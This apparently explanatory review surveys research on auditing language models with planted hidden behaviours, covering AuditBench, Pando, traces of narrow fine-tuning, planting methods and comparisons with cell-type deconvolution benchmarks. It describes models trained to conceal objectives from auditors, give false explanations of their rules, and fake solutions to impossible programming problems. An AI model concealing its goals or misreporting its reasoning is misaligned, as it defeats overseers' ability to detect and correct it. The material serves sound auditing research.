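Black-box methods could also reveal the objective. When Marks's team had their model write the user's messages, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the flaws. When the model completed a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. An investigator who took 20 of these third-person samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing answer, but would still have to recognise it. In the Llama replication, both methods almost never worked after the concealment training.

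The replication team then tried a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that fired when the model exploited several flaws and on the documents that described those flaws. This is a promising lead, but the team already knew the answer when they looked. In the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor who saw only its usual meaning might have ignored it. The team say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

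### Which tools helped in AuditBench

The agent's success rates over all 56 models were:

| Tools in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
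| Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the target's answers. Without it, the three black-box tools made almost no difference. The white-box tools did less well than the black-box tools with the helper, and their effect depended on how the team had trained the target. After mild concealment training, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but barely changed it for models trained on transcripts. After the stronger concealment training, agents with white-box tools did nearly 4 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

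Much of the lead of the best tool, text completion with a helper, also comes from the training method. With this tool, the agent found 87% of the behaviours planted with documents and mild concealment, and 83% of those planted with documents and strong concealment. These models had trained on plain text about PRISM-4, so asking them for plain text can make them reproduce some of it. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts with strong concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent perform worse.

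A helper model can supply 100 new prompts whenever the agent asks, and the agent can hint at what to look for. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools return one fixed analysis of 50 general prompts. The success rates therefore compare whole tools, including how much of the model's behaviour each one samples, and don't show that activations contain less information than answers.

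### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output without the agent. Some tools that scored well this way failed to improve the agent's success, which the team calls a tool-to-agent gap. This is partly because one of the scores comes from a judge that is told the planted behaviour and only has to recognise evidence for it, whereas the agent has to think of the behaviour first. For example, on a model trained to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The judge could easily connect this feature to the planted behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

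Agents also left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used text completion. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

Other tools led the agents away from methods that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries of 50 suspicious conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without Petri. They found the model's deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone, but its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

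A low success rate can therefore mean either that the tool reveals nothing about the behaviour or that the agent used it badly. Better agents may close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, so a tool that failed with Haiku 4.5 is worth retesting with a stronger agent.

### Could the investigator simply have asked?

A high success rate can also mislead when a report leaves out other methods. One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation. On the version trained on documents with mild concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with either prefilling or text completion when a helper model wrote the prompts, and neither method needs access to the activations. Reporting only the chat and sparse autoencoder results would therefore overstate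 the case for looking inside the model.

Recovering a planted answer is evidence for a white-box tool only if the investigator couldn't have got the same answer by asking or sampling the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder and express it as a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the model's answers so far, V any explanation it has given, W the output of the white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y, then

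0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the tool's output adds about the new answer, beyond what D, V and X provide. If it is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can improve the best prediction by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule correctly and completely, the term is zero. No white-box tool can then improve the best prediction, so tests on such a model can't distinguish a good tool from a useless one.

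The limit applies to the best possible use of the evidence, and real investigators fall short of that. A tool that contains no new information can still provide real uplift by helping them use the black-box evidence better, perhaps by drawing attention to something they had overlooked in the answers. Wang and colleagues approach the same problem by measuring how often each of 163 models with planted biases mentions its bias in its written reasoning, to learn why black-box auditing works for some biases and not others.

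### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

Zhong's team designed Pando to control what an investigator can learn by asking. Each of its 720 main models makes yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or breaking a safety policy. The input always has ten named fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. The model's hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of these fields, and this number is the tree's depth. A tree of depth 2 might check whether the car is new and then apply one of two price limits depending on the result.

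The team trained copies of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples each and kept those that followed their rule at least 95% of the time on new inputs. A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third also learned to explain it truthfully, and the rest learned to explain it with a false rule based on other fields. There are 20 models for each combination of type of explanation, depth and subject.

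The investigator sees ten inputs with the model's decisions. It may also see the output of one tool for the same ten inputs, so no tool gets to sample more of the model's behaviour than another. One language model, GPT-5.1, then works out a rule, and another applies it to 90 new inputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the planted model's decision. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

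| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | False explanation | True explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |

The gradient method measures how strongly each field's words affect the balance between "yes" and "no". RelP refines this method with special rules for passing credit back through the layers. The circuit tracer is designed to follow the computation through features inside the model.

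When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any other method, but when they gave false explanations, the investigator did worse than with the examples alone. The two gradient methods helped in all three conditions, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit in any. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points each way, so RelP's 4.7-point gain in the no-explanation condition is fairly secure, but the plain gradient's smaller gains are less certain.

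Results differed widely between simple and complicated rules, which the average does not show. With one relevant field, the investigator reached 94.4% accuracy from the examples alone, so there was little room for improvement. With two, RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four, accuracy was between 57% and 61% in every condition. A tree of depth 4 has 16 possible endings, and ten examples can show at most ten of them.

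RelP still helped with these complicated rules, though it improved accuracy only a little. Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the investigator named the right fields, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed fields and wrong ones. At depth 4, RelP raised this score from 34% to 57%. The investigator got better at identifying which fields mattered but couldn't work out the exact limits for each one.

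### What the tools were measuring

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong's team looked at the scores each tool gave to five fields in 80 of the car models. They split the variation in the scores into parts. One part depends on the field, since a tool may always score colour higher than condition. Another depends on the field's value, such as black or white. A third depends on whether the field is in that model's rule, and only this part helps an investigator find the rule.

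| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods track how the model uses a field, while the other tools mostly show what the model represents. A model that makes decisions about cars represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects the decision, so a tool that detects "colour" describes the activations correctly but doesn't help predict the decision.

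A simpler test shows the same pattern. If we pick one case where a field is in the rule and one where it isn't, RelP gives the first case the higher score 90% of the time, averaged over all ten fields. The sparse autoencoder scores do so about half the time, no better than chance. This test doesn't involve the investigator, so poor use of the tools can't explain the result.

These tools may still have been at a disadvantage. The team used sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing components that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma, and did not tune them or the logit lens to the planted models. Tuning would have been expensive, and training an autoencoder on relevant inputs could have given it information from more than the ten examples. The results therefore apply to untuned tools, which an auditor with little time would probably use.

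Gradients suit this test well. Every field in a Pando rule corresponds to a few words in the prompt, so adding up the effects of those words gives a score for the field. A tendency to agree with users need not correspond to any particular word, so the same calculation might reveal nothing about it. Zhong's team also checked which fields were relevant by changing each one and seeing whether the decision changed, which is close to what a gradient measures. This could favour gradients in the field scores, but not in the accuracy on new inputs.

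An AI research agent also tried to improve the results, testing 78 versions of the investigator in about 25 hours. The best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points in accuracy and used no fundamentally new source of information. This makes it less likely that a small change to the prompts would have substantially improved the other tools' results, though one automated search can't rule out a better method.

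### How good does the black-box baseline have to be?

How much a tool helps depends on how well the investigator does without it. Pando includes a program that tries 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that agree with all ten examples and predicts each new input by a vote among them. It uses neither the model's activations nor a language model. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for those with false ones. The language-model investigator scored 75.0% in both cases from the same examples. When RelP is compared with this program instead of that investigator, its lead falls from 4.7 to 2.6 points in the first case and from 3.7 to 0.2 in the second.

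The program has an unfair advantage, because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree. An auditor of a real model would not know what kind of rule to look for. The program was also worse at naming the relevant fields, with an F1 score of 68% for models with no explanation, against 78% for RelP, so RelP probably does provide information that the examples don't. But part of RelP's apparent advantage in accuracy exists because the investigator didn't make full use of the examples.

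More examples also reduce the need for white-box tools. With only three examples, RelP improved accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the improvement shrank as examples were added. Looking inside a model is most useful when there are few examples of its behaviour, for instance because the behaviour appears only in rare situations.

The choice of baseline matters even more in AuditBench. On models trained on documents with mild concealment, agents with white-box tools did better than agents with chat alone, but succeeded little more than half as often as agents that had text completion with a helper. Testers should therefore give the black-box investigator the same budget and as much engineering effort as the white-box one. Even then, the comparison covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask.

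## How the method of planting changes the result

In AuditBench, the best tool found far more of the behaviours planted with documents than of those planted with transcripts. Results like this raise the objection that a tool could pass a planted test by detecting traces of the planting, without being able to find a natural habit. An ordinary model picks up a bad habit from a small part of a huge and varied body of training data, whereas a tester usually plants one by briefly training a finished model on data that shows little else, and this training may leave traces of its own.

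### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. Another six played a game of giving hints about a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

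The team ran each organism and the model it came from on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the result:

δ = average of (h after planting − h before planting)

They did this separately for each of the first five tokens. The web text was unrelated to the planted behaviours, so if planting had changed only how a model deals with cakes, δ should contain little information about those behaviours.

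The team first used Patchscope, which inserts δ into a model's activations while it processes a short prompt and records which words the model predicts. On average, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted words were related to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of organism. The team also steered each organism by adding δ while it wrote. With δ added, the organism trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling the risk and doubling the return.

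An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had trained on. It could question both the organism and the original model, and it always had the organism's normal answers to 20 ordinary prompts:

| Extra evidence | Questions allowed | Found the broad aim | Gave a detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscope words and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Patchscope words and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
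| None | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of each organism's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Organisms built from three different models all got worse at predicting their training documents, as expected. On unrelated text, predictions improved for the organisms built from two of the models and got slightly worse for those built from the third, Gemma 3 1B. Replacing other directions in the Gemma organisms did about as much harm, so that result is hard to interpret.

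The traces seem specific to narrow training. When the team applied the same analysis to models given ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or nothing. Models adapted to a professional domain fell in between. A high score on the 33 organisms is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a behaviour that arose during broad training. The method could still help someone who suspects that a third party has secretly fine-tuned a model, because that training would probably be narrow too.

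### Three behaviours, seven ways to plant them

A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so a comparison of planting methods has to keep the behaviour equally strong across methods. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with three harmless behaviours: stating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each.

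They planted each behaviour with documents, with transcripts and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

For the seventh method, Szablewski's team put the behaviour into post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. OLMo's developers have published the 378,301 answer pairs from its DPO stage. The team altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs and reran the stage, to imitate a habit that a model picks up unintentionally from a few examples. Gemma's post-training data were not available, so they gave Gemma an extra training stage with the OLMo pairs.

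Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models gives 42 of the 61 organisms. The other 19 repeat some of these combinations with the training data in a different order or from a different source.

The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models within each family showed the behaviour at roughly the same rate. On 435 relevant prompts, the OLMo models showed the cake behaviour about 30% of the time, the Italian preference about 12% and the submarine habit about 77%. Most models were within 6 percentage points of the one with altered post-training, but the two cake models trained on documents were slightly more than 6 points below it. In the models used for the main results, the behaviour appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts.

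They then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. In the main tests, all four tools worked on the difference between the organism and an earlier version of the model. For the OLMo submarine models, the next table shows how much of the logit lens's probability fell on words related to submarines:

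| Planting method | Expression rate | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered post-training | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the weakest signal for the model that mentions submarines most often, one twentieth of the strongest. The model trained on transcripts alone has the strongest signal at that layer and the weakest signal one layer earlier. Someone who tested the logit lens on only one of these models, at one layer, could have concluded that it works very well or hardly at all.

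Few patterns held across the whole study. With both base models, the models with altered post-training were usually the hardest or second hardest for activation oracles and steering, but the logit lens gave an exception for Italian food. The rankings of the other planting methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Submarine models trained on wholly invented examples gave weaker signals than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets.

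Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the spread in scores. But the team had the resources to check this only for the cake models, which were generally hard to interpret, so their scores had less room to vary.

Part of the spread in scores may come from the comparison with an earlier model. When the activation oracle was given only the Italian-food organism's own activations, its scores were roughly the same for all planting methods. The large differences appeared when it was given the change in activations from the earlier model. Auditors of a finished product may have no suitable earlier model, and the tools generally did worse without one.

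### Learning the behaviour from another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Szablewski and colleagues used their organisms as teachers and always took the student from the other model family. This matters because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's preferences even from unrelated data, as when a student trained on lists of numbers picked up a preference for cats.

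They made 96 students and reported results for 87. They excluded one because its answers were incoherent, and eight because a language model could too easily guess the behaviour of some of their teachers from ordinary answers. Each student's expression rate roughly matched its teacher's.

To test the students, the team gave an activation oracle activations from 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A language model that didn't know the planted behaviour then had to guess it from the oracle's descriptions. It was right 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. The teacher's training made a large difference:

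| How the teacher learned the behaviour | Correct guesses for its students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO on a finished model | 6.0% |
| Altered post-training | 4.8% |

Model organisms with altered post-training scored 10.8%. A student of a simple DPO teacher is therefore at least as hard to interpret, and it takes much less compute to make. Altering OLMo's post-training took about four hours on four GPUs, whereas training a finished model took about half an hour on one. The team ran the other tools on only some of the students and found similar trends.

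Szablewski and colleagues suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the behaviour in the teacher's normal style. This explanation is plausible, but one group of students doesn't fit it well. Their teachers had no special training and showed the behaviour only because they were prompted to. These teachers' answers should also have been free of marks from unnatural training data, yet the oracle read their students particularly well. Some of these students showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts more often than other students did, up to 3.2% of the time, and some were easy to identify from ordinary answers. The comparison is therefore not a clean test of the explanation, but it does show that distillation alone doesn't guarantee a hard case.

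### Why two experiments on mixing disagree

If narrow training causes the traces, adding unrelated data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One piece of web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably find even the broad aim. They therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

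Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, but it had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without unrelated data, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Among the distilled students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

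The studies differ in whether they kept the behaviour equally strong. Minder's team always used the same 40,000 documents, so the added text could weaken the behaviour as well as the traces. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing one part web text with ten parts documents removed the traces, but the model also believed the false facts less. Szablewski's team compensated by changing the training. Their OLMo cake model trained by DPO, for example, saw about 6,750 cake examples with other data mixed in, but only 2,688 without it. Weaker behaviour may therefore explain some of the fading in Minder's study, but it can't explain all of it, because the other two models in that study lost much less of their false beliefs while their traces faded.

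The amount of training differs even more. With no other data mixed in, OLMo needed only 960 documents to reach the intended expression rate for cakes and 224 for Italian food. Minder's team found that using fewer documents also weakens the traces. The models in the later study may have overfitted so little that there was little trace for mixing to remove.

The studies also overlap less than they appear to. Minder's team tested mixing only on models trained on documents, while only two of the eight later comparisons involve such models, and the studies used different tools. Both results could be right if mixing hides the traces left by tens of thousands of similar documents but has no reliable effect after lighter training. Testing this would require varying the number of documents and the amount of unrelated data separately, with matched expression rates.

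Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both mixing experiments used models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. But using such small models limits what either experiment can show about the much larger ones in everyday use. Minder's team found traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the basic objection applies to larger models too. The findings on distillation and altered post-training come only from models with about a billion parameters and from habits with an obvious topic. Szablewski and colleagues say models of this size are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours such as deception. A larger model might learn a behaviour from fewer examples and show fainter traces, or it might represent the behaviour differently.

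### Models that planting has damaged

A planted model can express its behaviour at the intended rate but be broken in other ways. Wang and colleagues show two cake models with the same expression rate, one of which repeats itself when asked an ordinary question. They propose checking every organism against the model it came from on three points:

- Installation: the organism shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and much less often when only the trigger has changed.
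- Capability: it keeps its general knowledge, any relevant expertise and the quality of its conversation.
- Naturalness: its written reasoning resembles the original model's, and its activations don't give away the purpose of the training.

To measure the naturalness of the reasoning, a language model reads solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses which of the two models wrote each one. Guessing at random is right half the time, so the score is

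naturalness = 1 − (accuracy − 50%) / 50%

They applied the checks to 80 of the Pando car models and to the versions they had retrained on the same rules, using DPO. These are the average scores as percentages of the original Gemma model's:

| | Released models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 97% | 98% |
| Chat quality | 85.7% | 94% |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7% | 88% |
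| Naturalness of activations | 99% | 99% |

A score of 46.7% means the judge could tell the two models' reasoning apart about 77% of the time. The released models had almost none of the activation traces that Minder's team found elsewhere, so a tester who checked only for those traces would have missed the damage.

Damage to a model could make a white-box tool look worse than it is. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the four scores together explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. It did not necessarily do better on average after retraining. For RelP, the best white-box tool in the original tests, better chat quality went with slightly worse results, but this relationship was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several tools.

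Among the released models, the investigator did better on healthier ones with several tools, but also when shown only ten decisions and no tool output. A model's health can't help an investigator who sees only those decisions. This is because simple rules are easier to work out and also do less damage when planted. Comparing healthier models with less healthy ones would therefore have been misleading unless they had the same rule.

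Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski's OLMo models. The logit lens revealed more in models with better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and better chat quality (0.61). They then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 of the resulting models. Among models biased toward choosing low doses for Asian patients, those with more accurate medical answers revealed more through the Jacobian lens (0.49). Among models biased toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, those with better chat quality revealed less (−0.40).

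Planting can therefore bias a test in either direction. Traces of narrow training can make a tool look better than it is, while damage to the model can hide a behaviour that the tool would otherwise have found. The evidence for damage is a correlation, and results from the medical models show that its direction depends on the behaviour.

Attempts to remove one sign of planting can leave another. When Wang's team mixed chat data into the training of the medical models, the models' reasoning became easier to recognise in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% in the original model. The medical models had almost no activation traces without the chat data, so there was little for it to remove. The Pando collection includes a few models trained with web text mixed in, and their chat quality was about 37% below the original Gemma's.

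### What better planting would fix

These findings concern particular ways of planting, so one reply to the objection is to plant more carefully. Minder's team remain optimistic about using model organisms as tests, and the other two teams propose standards for them instead of abandoning them. Researchers also learned how much the planting method matters by planting the same answer in several ways. They could not have made this comparison with natural behaviours, whose causes are usually unknown.

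Szablewski and colleagues want developers to match expression rates across the models they compare, and to report those rates. AuditBench checked that every model showed its behaviour but didn't make the rates equal, so some of the differences between its training methods may reflect stronger or weaker behaviours. Matching removes much of this uncertainty, but matched models can still behave differently. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents had suitable expression rates, but a language model could often guess their habit from answers to unrelated prompts, so the team had to exclude them. Matching at one rate also can't show how rare a behaviour can be before a tool misses it. To find that limit, testers would have to train each family at several rates.

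Using several training methods prevents one unusual method from deciding the result. Suppose a tool's score varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of v and between training methods with a standard deviation of w. If a benchmark combines B behaviours with M methods, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√(v²/B + w²/M)

If v and w are both 20 percentage points (invented values), planting 14 behaviours by one method gives a standard error of 21 points. Adding more behaviours can never bring it below 20, but planting the 14 behaviours by seven methods reduces it to 9. The formula ignores interactions between method and behaviour, such as a method that makes cakes easy to detect but submarines hard. It also treats the methods as a random sample of the ways models acquire behaviours, which they are not. All seven methods in Szablewski's study act late in training, and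 the team expects behaviours learned earlier to be harder to find. Using several methods can therefore show how much a tool's score depends on the planting method, but not which score applies to an ordinary model.

Distilled students, especially those of DPO teachers, are hard test cases that take few resources to add. They can expose tools that depend on the style of the training data. But these cases may not be realistic, so a tool that fails on students might still find natural behaviours. Training can also damage the students. All but one passed a check that their answers made sense, but a model can pass that check and still have lost much of its knowledge.

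Checks for damage identify models that are too impaired to be a fair test. Wang and colleagues also recommend two ways to limit the damage. One is to use DPO, which preserved medical accuracy better than ordinary fine-tuning for all three biases. The other is to merge the planted model with the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

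In one model with a bias towards aggressive treatment for young patients, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to count as planted. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

These checks measure only how closely a model with planted behaviour resembles the original model in general, so a good score does not prove that the model represents that behaviour as an ordinary model would. The original would get a perfect score with no planted behaviour at all. Developers who train directly for high scores could also produce models that pass every check but are unrealistic in ways that nobody measured, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

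## Do results on planted cases carry over to natural behaviour?

A planted model can pass every check for damage and still differ from an ordinary model in ways that affect a tool. Testers therefore need a transfer test to find out whether a method's score carries over. This test scores the same methods on planted cases and on natural cases whose answer comes from another source. That source has to be independent of the methods, or the test measures only agreement, as the comparisons with participants' averages did for real air. Choosing a method requires only that the ranking carry over, but calibration requires the size of the error to carry over.

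### Numerical mixtures against real tumours

Researchers who estimate cell types in tissue have come closest to such a test, but they can rarely run it because it requires counting the cells by another technique. *CATD*, a pipeline for choosing between methods, notes that such counts are hard to obtain and that the few that exist come mostly from non-solid tissues.

In *Evaluating deconvolution methods using real bulk RNA-expression data for robust prognostic insights*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used breast tumours that other researchers had measured both as whole tissue and cell by cell. The cell-by-cell data gave them the share of each cell type in every tumour. They used the same data to make numerical mixtures, then ran the methods on the mixtures and on the real tissue. The estimates correlated better with the known shares in the mixtures than in the real tissue. The rankings of the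 methods also agreed less between mixtures and real tissue than within either kind of data (p < 0.001), so ordinary variation between datasets doesn't explain the difference.

Errors in the reference shares of each cell type might explain why results differ between the mixtures and the tumours. The shares are exact for the mixtures but only estimates for the tumours, since taking tissue apart destroys some kinds of cell more than others. These errors would lower the scores on real tissue even if the methods worked equally well there. They could also change the ranking by favouring methods that underestimate the cells lost most often.

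Numerical mixtures may also be too easy. *Heterogeneous pseudobulk simulation enables realistic benchmarking of cell-type deconvolution methods* (Hu and Chikina, 2024) shows that mixtures of randomly chosen cells vary less than real tissue does. If a gene's activity varies by 50% from cell to cell, the average of 100 random cells varies by only 5%. But if the gene is 20% more active than usual in all of one patient's cells, that patient's average will also be 20% higher, however many cells it includes. White and colleagues deliberately left out such variation to get a known answer free of technical and biological differences, but a transfer test has to include it.

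*Performance of computational algorithms to deconvolve heterogeneous bulk ovarian tumor tissue* found that methods are biased for or against particular cell types in both real and numerically mixed samples.

### Counting cells in the human brain

Huuki-Myers, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark of cellular deconvolution methods using a multi-assay dataset*, avoided relying on cell-by-cell sequencing for the answer. They cut thin sections from blocks of human prefrontal cortex, stained them for six broad cell types and counted the cells in microscope images. From neighbouring sections of 19 blocks they extracted RNA in several ways, which gave them 110 usable samples. They then tested six methods that had done well in earlier comparisons:

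| Method | Correlation with imaging | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisque | 0.54 | 14.1 |
| hspe | 0.53 | 14.3 |
| CIBERSORTx | 0.49 | 15.4 |
| MuSiC | 0.05 | 20.0 |
| BayesPrism | 0.01 | 15.9 |
| DWLS | 0.00 | 22.8 |

DWLS was one of the best methods when Avila Cobos and colleagues tested it on numerical mixtures of pancreas and blood cells. In the brain, its estimates did not correlate with the measured shares. This is a reason not to choose a method by its planted score, but the tissue changed as well as the kind of test. Bisque and an earlier version of hspe had already done best in another comparison on brain data, so the tissue may matter as much as whether the answers were planted.

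The errors are large. In the images, the median share was 23% for excitatory neurons and between 3% and 12% for each of the other types. Part of the error may come from the images, because the six medians add up to only 62%. If the methods divide the whole sample among these types, even correct estimates would average about 6 points higher than the imaging figures. Imaging and cell-by-cell sequencing also gave different results for the same blocks, with a correlation of 0.81 for inhibitory neurons but −0.41 for the cells that line blood vessels. Astrocytes are hard to outline in an image because their shapes are complicated. Leaving them out improved every method's correlation but hardly changed the ranking, except that hspe moved slightly ahead of Bisque.

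The methods may also have estimated each cell type's share of the RNA rather than its share of the cells. These differ because a large neuron contributes more RNA than a small support cell. When Huuki-Myers's team gave MuSiC the average nucleus size for each cell type, its correlation rose to 0.36.

Bisque's first place is less secure than it looks because its estimates depend on the proportions of cells in the reference data, which here came from the same tissue blocks. When the team used references with equal numbers of each cell type and averaged the results, Bisque's correlation fell to −0.02, while hspe's was still 0.47. The correlation covers all cell types together, so a method can raise its score just by estimating more neurons than microglia, a difference already present in a realistic reference. Li's team excluded Bisque from their main comparison because it depends on the reference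 proportions. Testing on a numerical mixture with the same proportions as the reference would not reveal this dependence.

BayesPrism is near the bottom of the table but was one of the two best methods in Li's main comparison, which covered eight types of cancer. It also did much better on the brain data with all the available genes than with the 151 selected for the main test. Rankings can therefore change with the natural tissue and the list of genes. Before attributing a change in ranking to planting, testers should check how much the ranking varies between natural datasets, as Li's team did with the breast tumours.

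Some conclusions carry over better than others. In colon samples, single-cell counts gave a median of 10% B cells in normal tissue and 3.1% in tumours. BayesPrism's estimates were 17.1% and 8.7%, so it overestimated both but correctly found fewer B cells in tumours. Even comparisons like this were often unreliable. Li's team compared the cell types that each method found to differ between conditions with those found by single-cell counts. Across the eight cancers, the best average F1 score was 0.35 under their stricter rule and 0.46 under a rule that also accepted trends in the right direction.

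*Projecting RNA measurements onto single cell atlases* compared methods on planted mixtures of RNA from three lung cancer cell lines and on 70 brain samples with counted cells, but a difference between those scores could come from the tissue. The brain dataset contains nearly everything needed for a test that avoids this problem. Testers could numerically mix the sequenced cells from each tissue block in the proportions found by imaging, then run the methods on both this mixture and the block's real RNA. The donor, tissue and proportions would then be the same in both cases.

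### Measuring the causes of natural behaviour

For a language model, the independent measurement can be an experiment on the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such experiments in a pipeline called CHIVE, released in August 2026:

1. Sample: the model being studied answers each prompt 30 times. For the main test, the team used 4,714 prompts, about nine tenths of them from real conversations with chatbots.
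2. Screen: another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. Edit the prompt: an agent proposes possible causes and changes the prompt to test them, usually in 10 to 15 experiments.
4. Measure: the model answers each edited prompt 30 times. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives the change in the behaviour's frequency.
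5. Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keeps only investigations with high scores.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake. Showing the function without the rest of the program made little difference.

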